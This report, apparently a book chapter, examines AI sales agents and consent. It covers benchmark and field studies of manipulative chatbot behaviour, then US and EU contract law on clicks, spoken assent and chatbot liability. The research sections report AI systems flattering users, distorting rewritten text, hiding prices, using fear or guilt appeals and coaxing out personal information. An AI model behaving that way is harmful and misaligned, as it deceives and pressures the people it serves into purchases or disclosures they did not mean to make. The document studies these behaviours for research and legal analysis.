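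Brand favouritism was among the easiest to recognize, and 31 of the 34 noticed it. In that example, someone asks what colour of light helps with sleep, and the assistant adds a list of night lights with prices. Only 19 noticed needless padding that kept the conversation going, 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 15 noticed that the assistant hid where its information came from.

The gap between 31 of 34 people here and 22.3% in the book experiment probably comes mostly from the difference in tasks. A shopper has asked for a recommendation, sees one reply and has no neutral version to compare it with. The advertisement for night lights was also easy to spot because nobody had asked for products. The interviews show that people can recognize a pattern under good conditions, but not that they would notice it during a purchase.

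Participants missed some patterns because they seemed like ordinary politeness. When an assistant congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication, one participant called the reply "heart-warming". People could also miss manipulation by a sales agent that is friendly and helpful until it makes its offer. In the hypothetical-choice experiment, Sabour and colleagues found that 86.8% of people in the financial group thought the manipulative agent had been helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. In the same group, 13.2% mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being prompted, rising to 28.9% for the agent with the list of tactics. The extra tactics made the agent easier to detect but no more successful.

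### How often models behave this way

The experiments with people used chatbots that researchers had told to persuade. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for AI models, measure similar behaviour in models without a sales goal. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt to count dark patterns, tested 14 models released in 2024 or earlier with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern. Three of the 14 models also judged the replies, and they found dark patterns in 48% of them on average. Rates for the individual models tested ranged from 30% to 61%.

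The category names can mislead. "Sneaking", the most common pattern at 79%, means changing the meaning of a text the user asked the model to rewrite or summarize, not adding hidden charges. "User retention", at 77%, covers attempts to build a sense of friendship with the user. Kran and colleagues point out that models built to sell subscriptions might show other patterns, such as shaming people who decline.

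*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model talked for up to six turns with a simulated user instructed to press for a bad response, and another model then judged whether a particular behaviour had occurred. Across 48,540 conversations, the models showed the helpful behaviours being tested 68.7% of the time, but avoided the harmful ones only 53.1% of the time. The rate of avoiding harmful behaviour ranged from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

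On a small group of financial tests, the models avoided harmful behaviour 74.2% of the time but showed the desired behaviour only 54.1% of the time. One recurring fault was leaving out important caveats when giving financial information, similar to what went wrong on Dana's call. The models did far worse at letting a conversation end. They avoided messages that might draw the user back only 1.7% of the time.

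Comparing DarkBench's 48% with ImpactBench's failure rate of about 47% doesn't show whether models have improved, because the benchmarks cover different behaviour. Neither figure estimates how often that behaviour happens in normal use, since both benchmarks try to provoke it. In ImpactBench, the pressure comes from the user. In one conversation, a simulated user demanded a definite answer about a job offer until GPT-5.6 Terra told them to turn it down. On a sales call, the pressure would more likely come from the company's instructions.

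The judging is also imperfect. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, although it was one of the ten models tested and came second. A majority of human experts agreed with its verdict in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

Google DeepMind ran the Gemini study on its own model and measured both how often the model used manipulative tactics and how they affected people. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained at least one such tactic when its instructions called for them. The figure was still 8.8% when the AI had only a goal and instructions not to deceive. On most outcomes, though, the more manipulative version changed no more minds than the other. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the person agreeing, perhaps because these appeals put people off or because the AI used them on people who were already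 resisting.

An agent that scores low on a test of manipulative language may therefore still have substantial influence. The test also might not detect an agent that leaves out a price while using neutral language.

### Purchases and personal information outside the laboratory task

Companies can run trials on customers who are spending their own money. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports one such trial of Javo, a sales agent made by Tannenbaum's own company. From May to September 2026, the company randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to see Javo, no agent, or an agent built on a general-purpose model. On 20 of the sites, it also assigned some visitors to the site's human chat staff. Both AI agents told visitors that they were AI.

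Offering website visitors a chat with Javo, an AI sales agent, raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). On sites with human staff, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo bought something or became customers in some other way, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. Each conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with staff. An AI agent can therefore increase the amount of selling without being better at it than a person, because a company can afford to have it talk to everyone.

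Part of Javo's training was a refined version of the photo company's script test. Its maker took pairs of seller replies from similar points in real conversations and trained the model to prefer replies followed by progress, such as a booking, over replies after which the customer stalled or left. The maker also trained Javo not to invent terms, and checked prices and discounts against each site's data before showing them. Javo may therefore be safer than an agent that a less careful company would use.

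Tannenbaum reports that returns, complaints and unsupported product claims stayed within limits the company had set in advance. These measures are the trial's best evidence about mistaken purchases, but they are indirect, since many mistaken customers may never complain. The company also stopped counting refunds and cancellations 30 days after the trial ended, which could be too soon to include those from customers who signed up for a free month late in the trial.

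The paper also describes a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues on loan renewals. Their chatbots sold as well as skilled staff when customers did not know they were talking to software, but telling customers at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. This disclosure had a far larger effect than the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment. However, the two disclosures concerned different things, and people are more used to chatbots now, so the comparison does not show which kind of warning works better today.

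Less of this evidence comes from telephone calls. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) compared an AI caller with human callers, using seven experienced evaluators who scored the recordings without knowing which was which. The AI matched people at introducing itself and explaining the product, but did worse at answering objections until the developers revised it. The scores measure how good a call sounded to experts and do not show what a customer would have understood.

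People can also give away information without realizing what they have permitted. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 502 participants that compared ordinary chatbots with ones designed to collect personal details. The chatbots designed for this obtained significantly more personal information. The most effective kind offered sympathy and shared stories about other people's experiences, and participants considered it little riskier than an ordinary chatbot.

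Disclosing personal information to a chatbot comes closer to unintended consent than choosing a book does. Someone who tells a sympathetic chatbot about an illness has decided to mention it in that conversation, but may not have decided to let a company store it or use it for advertising. Zhan and colleagues measured what people disclosed and how risky the exchange felt, so we can't tell from their results whether people accepted later uses of the information or never thought about them.

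### An experiment on mistaken agreement

To measure unmeant consent, an experiment would need to charge people real money, test later what they thought they had agreed to, and compare the AI agent with a human seller. Suppose the photo company randomly sends customers who need help to an AI agent trained to sell the premium plan, a human seller who makes the same offer on commission, or a web page that states the price above the button. The company gives the plan to everyone who accepts and charges them when the free month ends.

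A few days after the sale, researchers contact half of the buyers and ask what, if anything, they agreed to. They ask this open question first because a question like "Did you agree to pay $15 a month?" would tell buyers the answer. They then ask about the price, the date of the first payment and how to cancel. They don't contact the other half until after the first charge, because the questions would remind people to cancel. This group's cancellations and complaints show how buyers act without a reminder.

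Some people will have understood the price and forgotten it. People who bought through the web page provide a rough check, because they had the price in front of them when they clicked. If 8% of them can't recall a monthly charge a few days later, a similar percentage among the AI agent's buyers would be weak evidence that the conversation misled anyone.

A memory test will miss people who knew the terms but gave in to pressure. The researchers should therefore also ask buyers why they agreed, and let them cancel in writing without anyone trying to change their minds. This would help distinguish a buyer who knows the price but cancels at once, saying she only wanted to end the call, from one who cancels because she has found a cheaper plan.

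The results should count mistakes among all the customers who received the offer, as well as among those who accepted it. In an invented example, the human seller gets 100 acceptances from every 1,000 customers, and 20 of those buyers do not know about the charge. The AI agent gets 160 acceptances, 48 of them from buyers who do not know. The share of buyers who are mistaken rises from 20% to 30%. A comparison of sales alone would count all 60 extra sales as the agent's advantage, but the agent also made 28 extra mistakes, so nearly half of that advantage came from people who had not agreed to pay.

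The result could also favour the AI. An agent that answers questions patiently might make 160 sales with only ten mistaken buyers, which would be more sales and fewer mistakes than the human had. Testing several versions of the agent would help show whether mistakes come from using AI at all, from training it on sales, or from a script that omits the price.

By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need to question about 290 buyers in each group to distinguish a mistake rate of 20% from one of 30%. If one customer in ten accepts the human seller's offer and researchers question half of the buyers, the human seller's group would need about 5,800 customers. That is far fewer than the millions of visitors in the Javo trial, although human sales calls cost much more than website visits.

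The study's ethics are a bigger obstacle than its size. If the hypothesis is right, the researchers would be taking money from people who never agreed to pay it. They could refund every charge at the end, but a surprise payment can still push someone into an overdraft. Asking people beforehand to join a study of sales tactics would put them on their guard and probably make mistakes look rarer than they are. A company that already sells through an agent could study its existing script instead, adding only questions and refunds to sales it was making anyway, but it would have to be willing to publish the results.

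## When does contract law treat a click or a spoken yes as binding?

A judge deciding whether Dana owes $15 a month would start with what a reasonable person would take her words to mean, whereas the researchers in that experiment would ask what she thought she had agreed to. In *Sellers v. JustAnswer LLC* (2021), the California Court of Appeal gave the usual statement of this objective theory, that the parties' assent depends on "the reasonable meaning of their words and acts", and not on intentions they kept to themselves.

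Under a Restatement rule that the Ninth Circuit's *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022) applies to websites, conduct counts as assent only if the person meant to engage in it and knew, or had reason to know, that the other side might infer agreement. Dana has therefore agreed to nothing if the agent mistakes her cough for a yes, but she may well have made a contract if she says "yes" on purpose while distracted.

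The main justification is that other people must be able to rely on what they hear. *Getting a Bad Wrap* (2025), a law review article on online contracts in California, adds that commerce would be much slower without standard terms that nobody negotiates. The theory can protect customers too. If the agent had told Dana that premium was free for good, the company could not get out of that promise by proving that it privately meant thirty days.

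Contract law can bind people who signal agreement without having decided to agree, and extra warnings do not always protect them. Proskauer's *Beyond the Screen* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a scam victim who had sent money through a Bitcoin Depot kiosk. The screen had displayed "ARE YOU BEING SCAMMED?", but he still confirmed, wrongly, that the destination wallet was his own. The judge sent his case to private arbitration under the kiosk's terms of service. The man did not dispute that he had accepted those terms, and the operator had seen only a customer pressing the right buttons.

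### How courts test a click

Much of the US case law on clicks comes from disputes about arbitration. A customer sues, and the company replies that its terms of service require private arbitration and bar class actions. The judge must then decide whether the customer accepted those terms, which were usually behind a link. A customer who wins on this point may continue the lawsuit but has not yet won a refund.

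Two decisions of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reached opposite results on whether a click counted as agreement. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people clicked a button to download free software and would have had to scroll down the page to see any mention of a licence. The court held that they had not agreed to the licence. In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), the registration screen had a notice below the button that creating an account meant agreeing to the terms. The screen was uncluttered and the link to the terms was blue, and the court held that the customer had agreed to them.

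The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, stated the resulting test in two parts in *Berman*. Unless the company can show that the customer actually knew about the terms, the website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of them, and the customer must do something that unambiguously shows agreement. The websites in that case failed both parts because they displayed the notice in tiny grey type above a large green "continue" button and did not tell users that pressing the button meant accepting the terms.

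Lawyers sort online agreements by how the company seeks assent. The last column below gives invented equivalents for a conversation.

| Type | What the company treats as assent | Usual result in US courts | Equivalent in a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsewrap | Using the site, with the terms behind a link | Courts seldom enforce it | "By staying on the line, you accept our terms." |
| Sign-in wrap | Pressing a button that the customer needs for something else, such as "Sign up" | Depends on the notice and its wording | "By giving me your email address, you accept our terms." |
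| Clickwrap | Ticking a box or pressing a button marked "I agree" | Courts usually enforce it | "Do you accept our terms, yes or no?" |
| Scrollwrap | Scrolling through the full terms, then pressing "I agree" | Courts usually enforce it | The agent reads out every term and then asks. |

Courts enforce clickwraps even against people who never read the terms. The click is still good evidence of assent because it has no other purpose. In a sign-in wrap, the customer presses the button to get an account or a product, and the company wants the same press to count as agreement to its terms. Dana's "okay, sure" is weaker evidence of assent for the same reason when she says it partly to end the call.

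The real case closest to hers is *Sellers v. JustAnswer*. The plaintiffs each paid $5, thinking they were buying the answer to one question. The company enrolled them in a membership and charged them $46 a month until they noticed. The payment page gave the monthly price in smaller print than "Join for $5". A still smaller line below the "Start my trial" button linked to 26 pages of terms. The California Court of Appeal held that this line was too inconspicuous to bind the plaintiffs to arbitration. It judged the notice in light of the whole transaction, a low-priced trial that turned into a recurring charge. California's legislature had already identified such transactions as a common way for people to pay for things without realizing it.

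JustAnswer later changed the page, and more customers sued. Some had seen a pre-ticked box beside the words "I agree to the Terms of Service", above a button marked "Connect now". In *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that these customers were not bound, because the page did not tell them which action would count as agreement. The court added that the result might have been different if they had ticked the box themselves.

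In *Quamina v. JustAnswer LLC* (2024), a trial judge in the Northern District of California sent the claims of one customer, Renee Pettit, to arbitration. She had seen a page that said "By clicking 'Confirm now,' I agree", with a bright blue link to the terms. Her argument that JustAnswer had misled her about the price also went to the arbitrator. A few words on a page can therefore determine who hears a complaint about consent the user did not mean to give, as well as whether a contract exists.

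### Does the company have to explain what a yes will do?

The federal appeals courts disagree about how explicit a company must be. In the Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass Inc.* (2025), a woman bought a month of fitness classes for $39. She clicked "Continue" several times and then "Redeem now". According to one screen, she accepted the terms "by signing up", but the button on that screen was labeled "Continue". The majority found this too ambiguous to bind her to arbitration. Judge Bybee, dissenting, pointed out that she had passed three notices and knew that her membership would renew at $79.

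The majority and the dissent were partly discussing different obligations. Someone can decide to pay $79 a month without deciding to give up the right to sue in court, so her knowledge of the price is weak evidence that she accepted the arbitration clause.

Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the *Godun* opinion and a separate concurrence criticizing the rule it applied. In his view, the Ninth Circuit had come close to requiring specific wording. Paper contracts never required it, because a court could infer assent from conduct if the person should have known how the other side would understand that conduct. He preferred the Second Circuit's approach, which has accepted "I agree" without a "by clicking" clause. He conceded that the stricter rule gives companies a clear standard to follow.

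Nelson's history is persuasive, but there is a practical argument for the stricter rule. The company writes the page and can remove the doubt with one sentence, while a customer can only guess. That argument seems even stronger for speech. In the recorded game conversations described earlier, about two in five uses of "okay" did something other than agree, so inferring a contract from an "okay" is riskier than inferring one from a click on a labelled button.

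Decisions in 2026 have continued to depend on small differences. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) compares three of them:

- In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks*, a video subscriber was not bound by terms that the company had linked in small grey text beneath two large red buttons.
- In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage*, a man who clicked "Calculate" on a mortgage site was bound, because the notice was directly below the button and he could expect a continuing relationship. The court called the question of conspicuousness close.
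- In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, the judge held two users to terms they had accepted by clicking "I agree" on a later screen. A third had only clicked "Continue" on an older screen, and the judge let his or her claims go ahead in court.

ClassPass has since won a similar dispute, *Blackburn v. ClassPass USA LLC*, in which a judge found that another customer had received adequate notice and agreed to the terms. But good notice was not enough in *Wong v. LaserAway*, a July 2026 decision described in TCPAWorld's *"Get More Info" Is Not an Agreement* (2026). The judge accepted that visitors would see the terms but found that a click on the site did not clearly express agreement to them.

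### Terms presented in a chat

Putting terms in a chat window has not made them easier to enforce. JustAnswer told customers on its chat screen that a "Disclaimer" covered their conversation. The word linked to a page that linked to the terms of service, and the Northern District of California found this too indirect. The company also texted some customers a link to the terms after they had started talking to an expert. The texts did not bind them either, because customers did not have to open the messages to use the service and would not expect a text to contain a contract for something they thought they had already bought.

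In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, decided on August 13, 2026, the judge held that neither the sign-up screen nor the chat screen for xAI's chatbot Grok had formed a contract. xAI had relied on its terms of service to try to move a privacy lawsuit over Grok to Texas. According to *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge thought the user should have expected some terms, since he had chosen to open an account and had repeatedly discussed his health and finances with Grok. But the sign-up notice came after a line for people who already had accounts, and a new user would probably stop reading at that line. On the chat screen, the notice was at the bottom of the page, far from the box where users typed.

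OpenAI's wording is more direct. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, ChatGPT's homepage told visitors they agreed to the terms "by messaging ChatGPT". This identifies the act that counts as agreement, as the Ninth Circuit requires, although a court would still have to find the notice conspicuous. Someone whose first message asks about a rash also accepts a contract by sending it, but only because a line on the screen gives the message that effect.

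Some companies go further and treat silence as agreement. An article in the National Law Review describes a court that held a consumer to an arbitration clause because the consumer had not replied "stop" to a series of text messages. The article calls the result unusual. In a 2026 case about an employer's arbitration programme, the Ninth Circuit took the ordinary view that "silence alone does not constitute assent" (Ballard Spahr, 2026). The employer had sent four emails about the programme but could not show that the worker had opened any of them. A company whose AI agent says "I'll start premium tomorrow unless you tell me not to" would have trouble relying on a customer's failure to object.

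### Agreements made by voice

Most contracts in the United States do not need to be in writing. The main exceptions come from state laws known as statutes of frauds, which typically require signed written evidence for sales of land, sales of goods for $500 or more, and agreements that cannot be performed within a year. Dana's plan costs $15 a month and she can cancel at any time, so these rules probably do not help her. They could help someone whom an agent talks into a fixed two-year contract.

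Where the law requires a signature, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 allows an electronic one, which it defines to include an electronic sound. A recorded "I agree" could therefore serve as a signature if the speaker intended it to be one. Saying "Okay, sure" at the end of a support call is much weaker evidence of that intention.

When another law requires a company to give consumers information in writing, the Act lets the company provide it electronically if the consumer agrees under the Act's conditions. A spoken statement or a recording of one does not count as an electronic record for this purpose unless some other law allows it. This rule does not make spoken contracts invalid. The photo company could still use its recording as evidence that Dana said yes, but generally could not use it in place of a written notice that the law required her to receive.

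A spoken yes can also grant permission. Orrick (2026) reports a federal appeals ruling that people can consent aloud to automated calls, even though a regulation had required written consent for some of those calls. The court defined express consent as positive, direct and unequivocal, leaving nothing to inference. An "mm-hm" would probably not meet that definition. Telephone-selling rules and laws on recording calls impose further conditions.

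### Contracts with a company's software

Dana cannot escape the contract just because no human at the company heard her. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, recognizes contracts between a person and an "electronic agent", meaning software that acts without a person reviewing each step. That definition probably covers modern AI agents, as Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) explains. E-SIGN has a similar provision, and New York has its own electronic signature law.

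Under Section 14 of UETA, a person can form a contract with software by doing something that she is free to refuse and that she knows, or has reason to know, will cause the software to complete the transaction. This is close to the Restatement's rule. If Dana says "okay" to what sounds like a step in the repair, she may have no reason to know that the agent will start a subscription, so her answer may not satisfy Section 14.

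Section 10 also lets a person undo an error she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the software gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. She must notify the other side promptly after learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return or destroy anything she received, and not have benefited from it. The company cannot remove this right through its terms of service.

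Section 10 clearly covers someone who types 1,000 when she means 100 and has no chance to fix it. An agent that reads back "one thousand boxes, is that right?" and waits for an answer gives her that chance. Dana's mistake is harder to classify. She said the words she meant to say but misunderstood what they committed her to. A court might count that as an error in dealing with the agent, or it might limit Section 10 to slips in giving an instruction.

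The condition about benefits is also hard to apply. If the premium service has been storing Dana's new pictures for a month, the company can argue that she has used it. She could answer that the free month was a separate benefit and that she never used anything under the paid plan, but that argument works only if a court treats the trial and the subscription as two transactions.

### When the user's own agent agrees

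If Dana's own assistant accepts the trial on a website, she may owe the money even though she never saw the terms. UETA allows software to make contracts even if nobody reviews what it does, and its official commentary treats the software as a tool whose actions bind the person using it. E-SIGN also requires the action to be legally attributable to that person, but doesn't define when an action is attributable.

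An assistant's action is easy to attribute to the user when the assistant does what the user asked. Proskauer gives harder examples, such as an assistant told to buy running shoes for less than $100 that orders a pair for £250. Under the objective theory, a shop that received an ordinary order with the user's payment details would have a strong case for relying on that order, because the shop could not see the user's limit. If the assistant had sent the limit with the order, the shop would have much less reason to think the user had agreed to pay more.

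In *Contracting By Agent*, Patel (2026) argues that when an assistant accepts terms for a user, a court would still have to decide which terms she accepted, what counted as acceptance, when it happened, and how much choice she had left to the assistant. In one of his examples, a household shopping agent replaces a product with an equivalent one whose terms start a recurring subscription. The user gave permission to shop, and perhaps to accept substitutes, but it is hard to argue that she agreed to a subscription. Because such users had no realistic chance to read the standard terms, Patel thinks they may also have a better argument than ordinary online shoppers that those terms are unfair.

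The test for websites works poorly when an AI assistant reads the terms for a customer. Judges ask what a reasonably prudent internet user would have noticed, but an assistant can read grey text on a grey background as easily as a headline. If courts treated everything the assistant read as notice to the customer, hiding terms from people would no longer stop a shop from enforcing them. If courts counted only what the customer saw, a shop might be unable to enforce even clear terms against people who use assistants.

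UETA's right to undo errors is unlikely to fill this gap. Proskauer suggests that Section 10 may be relevant when an assistant misunderstands its instructions. But the right described above covers a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's software, and here her own software made the mistake.

In Europe, an AI agent's act generally binds the user only within the authority the user gave it (Rida, 2025, *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*). The exception is apparent authority, where the other side had good reason to believe that the agent was allowed to act. The EU's new digital identity wallets could carry a statement that an agent may spend, say, up to €100 for a particular person, and a shop could check that limit before accepting the order.

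### The European order button

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 also has a rule to protect people who do not realize that they are agreeing to pay. A trader taking a paid order electronically must make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay. If the consumer orders with a button, its label must say "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. The trader must also display the main terms, including the price, directly before the order. If the trader breaks the rule on acknowledgement and labelling, the consumer is not bound.

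In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a case about a hotel booking, the EU's Court of Justice held that judges must look only at the words on the button and cannot use the rest of the page to clarify an unclear label. The Sixth Circuit did roughly the opposite in *Dahdah*, where it relied on the layout of two screens and the kind of transaction.

The European rule concerns the label on the button, while the American arbitration cases are mostly about terms behind a link. Under the European rule, "Redeem now" and "Start my trial" would be poor labels for a button that commits someone to monthly payments, even if the link to the terms was large and blue. People could still press a correctly labelled button without thinking, but the rule makes it harder for a company to present an order as a free gift or a technical step.

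The rule applies less clearly to Dana's voice call, which has no button. In a text chat, the duty to get an explicit acknowledgement would plainly matter, and "okay, sure" after "happy to go ahead with premium?" does not acknowledge a duty to pay. For telephone sales, the directive lets each member state require the trader to confirm the offer and wait for the consumer's signature or written consent. Whether Dana is bound could therefore depend on which country she was in and on whether a court treated the call as an electronic order, a telephone sale or both.

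### Is Dana's "okay, sure" binding?

In the United States, the photo company would first point to the end of the call, when the agent asked whether Dana was happy to go ahead with premium and she said "Okay, sure". The agent had already told her that the plan would renew at the standard rate on the card the company had. It never mentioned $15, but that doesn't automatically invalidate the contract, because parties can sometimes agree to a price by referring to a published rate.

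Dana would ask the judge to consider the whole call, in which the agent presented premium as part of the repair and answered her question about paying only for that day. A reasonable person in her position might have thought she was accepting a free month and would hear from the company before it charged her.

A judge could accept part of each argument and find that Dana agreed to the trial but not to the paid plan. The objective theory allows this because it requires both sides to have outwardly agreed to the same thing. But a judge who gave more weight to the final question and answer could hold her to both.

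The two-part test does not settle Dana's case. Judges know how to assess font sizes and the distance between a notice and a button, but they have no established way to decide whether a spoken sentence was conspicuous. They could consider how fast the agent spoke, whether it paused, and what it said next. The second part is uncertain too. The agent did not explain that "yes" would start a paid subscription, which counts against the company under the Ninth Circuit's rule. However, the court developed that rule for terms behind a link, and the company would reply that Dana was answering a direct question about the plan itself.

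Dana's best argument may be that the company had reason to know how Dana understood the trial. Under the Restatement, if two parties understand an agreement differently, and only one had reason to know what the other meant, the innocent party's meaning prevails. Suppose hundreds of earlier customers had cancelled on the day of their first charge and told the company they thought the trial ended by itself. The company would then have reason to know how people understood its script, and could hardly claim to have relied innocently on Dana's yes.

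Her question in turn 4, "Do I have to pay for this?", raises a harder version of the same point. A human salesperson who heard it would know she was unsure about the price. Courts can treat an agent's actions as those of the company that deployed it, but it is much less settled whether they should also treat the company as knowing everything its software could have worked out from what a customer said.

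## Can a user undo an agreement won by deception, pressure or manipulation?

Even if the judge finds that Dana's "okay, sure" made a contract for the paid plan, Dana can ask the court to release her because of how the company got that answer. She could argue misrepresentation, mistake, duress, undue influence or unconscionability. Courts developed these defences for dealings between people, and an AI agent can influence a customer heavily without meeting the conditions of any of them.

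### Void and voidable contracts

Most of the defences make a contract voidable, which means the wronged person can cancel it, or keep it if the deal turned out well. If Dana cancels, each side gives back what it received. The company would return her payments, and she might have to pay something for the storage she used. She can also lose the right to cancel by waiting. If she learns the truth in March and keeps using premium until September, a court may decide that she has accepted the contract.

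A void contract has no legal effect from the start. Physical force is one cause, as Morris explains in *Defenses to Intent to Contract*. If someone grabs Dana's hand and presses her finger on the "buy" button, there is no contract to cancel.

Deception about what a person is agreeing to, which lawyers call fraud in the execution, can have the same result. Under the Restatement, apparent assent has no effect if a misrepresentation about the contract's character or essential terms produced it and the person neither knew those terms nor had a reasonable opportunity to learn them. Suppose the agent asks Dana to say "I accept" to test her microphone, then uses the recording to open a loan. She has a strong case that no loan agreement exists, though it would be weaker if the loan terms had been on her screen while she spoke. In the original call, the agent mentioned a plan, a trial and a renewal,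 so Dana had some opportunity to realize that it was selling her something.

### False statements and half-truths

Dana must show three things to cancel for misrepresentation: that the company made a false or misleading statement of fact, that the statement was fraudulent or material, and that she agreed because of it and was justified in relying on it. A statement is material if it is likely to lead a reasonable person to agree. "The trial stops by itself" would meet all these conditions.

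Dana does not have to prove that anyone at the company meant to deceive her, because it is enough that the false statement was material. Morris notes that even an innocent false statement can make a contract voidable. In an example from CALI's *Fraud and Misrepresentation*, a bookseller tells a customer, without checking, that a copy of *Oliver Twist* is a first edition. It is actually a third edition worth half the price. A company that lets an agent improvise answers about its prices is in a similar position.

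The agent in Dana's call said nothing false, which makes her case harder. According to Page's old treatise on contracts, in *What Amounts To Misrepresentation*, an incomplete description of the terms does not invalidate a contract if the seller makes no positive misstatement. Under the stricter modern rules that Morris describes, deliberately steering someone away from a fact counts as misrepresentation, and so can silence when the other person is already mistaken. When Dana asked whether she would have to pay, the agent told her only about today, which was a half-truth. The company would answer that the agent mentioned the renewal in its next turn.

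Its remark that losing the pictures would be awful does not help her, because it is an opinion. Courts also tolerate a lot of exaggeration and guesswork from sellers. A contracts lecture captioned on Amara gives the example of a salesman who bets that a customer will get plenty of dates in his new suit.

### Mistake

Dana could instead argue that she misunderstood the agreement, without proving that the agent misled her. But courts seldom release someone from a contract for a mistake that only one side made. She would have to show that her mistake concerned a basic assumption of the deal and mattered substantially to the exchange. She would also have to show either that the company caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

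Dana must also not have accepted the risk of being wrong. Someone who hears "the standard rate" and doesn't ask what it is has arguably accepted that the figure may disappoint her. Dana's belief that the company would ask again before charging her is more likely to qualify, and her question about paying gave the company some reason to know she was confused.

Companies can use this defence too. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer who bargained with a shop's chatbot until it produced a code for an 80% discount. The shop's owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. If the dispute had reached a court, the owner could have argued that anyone has reason to suspect an error when a support chatbot offers them 80% off.

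### Threats and unfair persuasion

Duress by threat requires an improper threat that leaves the victim no reasonable alternative and causes the agreement. Morris explains that even an unusually timid victim can claim duress, because the test is whether the threat worked on that person. If the photo company has no right to close Dana's account, the threat "Accept, or I delete the account tonight" is probably improper. Whether she has a reasonable alternative may depend on whether she can download ten years of pictures before midnight.

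Most sales pressure falls well short of this. A warning that the free month disappears if she hangs up threatens only the loss of an offer, and asking her four times is annoying but not a threat.

Undue influence covers unfair persuasion without a threat. Usually, the persuader must either dominate the other person or have a relationship with them that justifies their trust that he will look after their interests. In *Hodge v. Shea* (1969), which Morris reprints, a doctor agreed to buy land from a seriously ill 75-year-old patient who depended on his house calls. The doctor knew that the patient loved new Cadillacs and offered one as part of the price. The total came to about $362 an acre for land worth $1,200 an acre. The South Carolina court refused to enforce the sale. The doctor had used a known weakness to cloud his patient's judgment, and an AI agent with access to a customer's history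 could do the same.

Dana had dealt with the photo company's agent for only a few minutes, so she would struggle to prove a relationship like that. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot every night for a year has a better argument, especially if the chatbot has encouraged her to rely on it. A court would still have to decide whether the doctrine covers trust in software.

California law gives more weight to the persuader's methods. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a teacher's superiors came to his home and urged him to resign after he had gone about forty hours without sleep. The court let his undue-influence claim proceed and listed common signs of overpersuasion, including an unusual time or place, a demand to finish at once, heavy emphasis on the dangers of delay, several persuaders, and no chance to consult an adviser. An AI agent that messages a worried customer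 at two in the morning could produce most of these signs by itself.

### Unfair bargains

A court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, and American judges usually look for two kinds of unfairness. Procedural unfairness concerns how the company got the user to agree, for instance by hiding a term or leaving the user no real choice. Substantive unfairness concerns what the contract requires. Many courts require some of each but accept less of one if there is more of the other.

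Dana would have a good argument if her five-minute call had signed her up for ten years of storage with no way to cancel. But her plan costs $15 a month, she can cancel at any time, and it may be worth the price. The defence fits her case poorly because her complaint is that she never decided to buy the plan, which a fair price doesn't fix.

### Does the company answer for what its agent said?

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told him he could book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. He paid $1,630.36 for two flights, but the airline refused the reduction, citing a web page linked in the chatbot's answer that ruled out applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from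 its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which the member called "a remarkable submission", and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and carelessly made, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal did not expect him to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him $650.88, the difference between what he paid and the reduced fare with taxes and charges. This compensated him without cancelling the ticket contract, which is useful to someone who has already taken the flight.

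The decision is a weak precedent. In a message to other academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law lecturer Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. But a German appeal court has since reached a similar conclusion with fuller reasons. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, sued a cosmetic-treatment company whose chatbot had called its two directors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They had no such qualification, and the company said that the chatbot's source material contained no such claim.

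On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial conduct. The court accepted that no human had decided on any particular answer, but said the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it, as it showed when it added an instruction and a keyword filter after the complaint. The court also rejected the argument that people know AI makes mistakes. It reasoned that many customers trust computers more than people, and that a company that expected distrust would be unlikely to install a chatbot. It did not decide whether a user who provokes a false answer with leading questions deserves the same protection.

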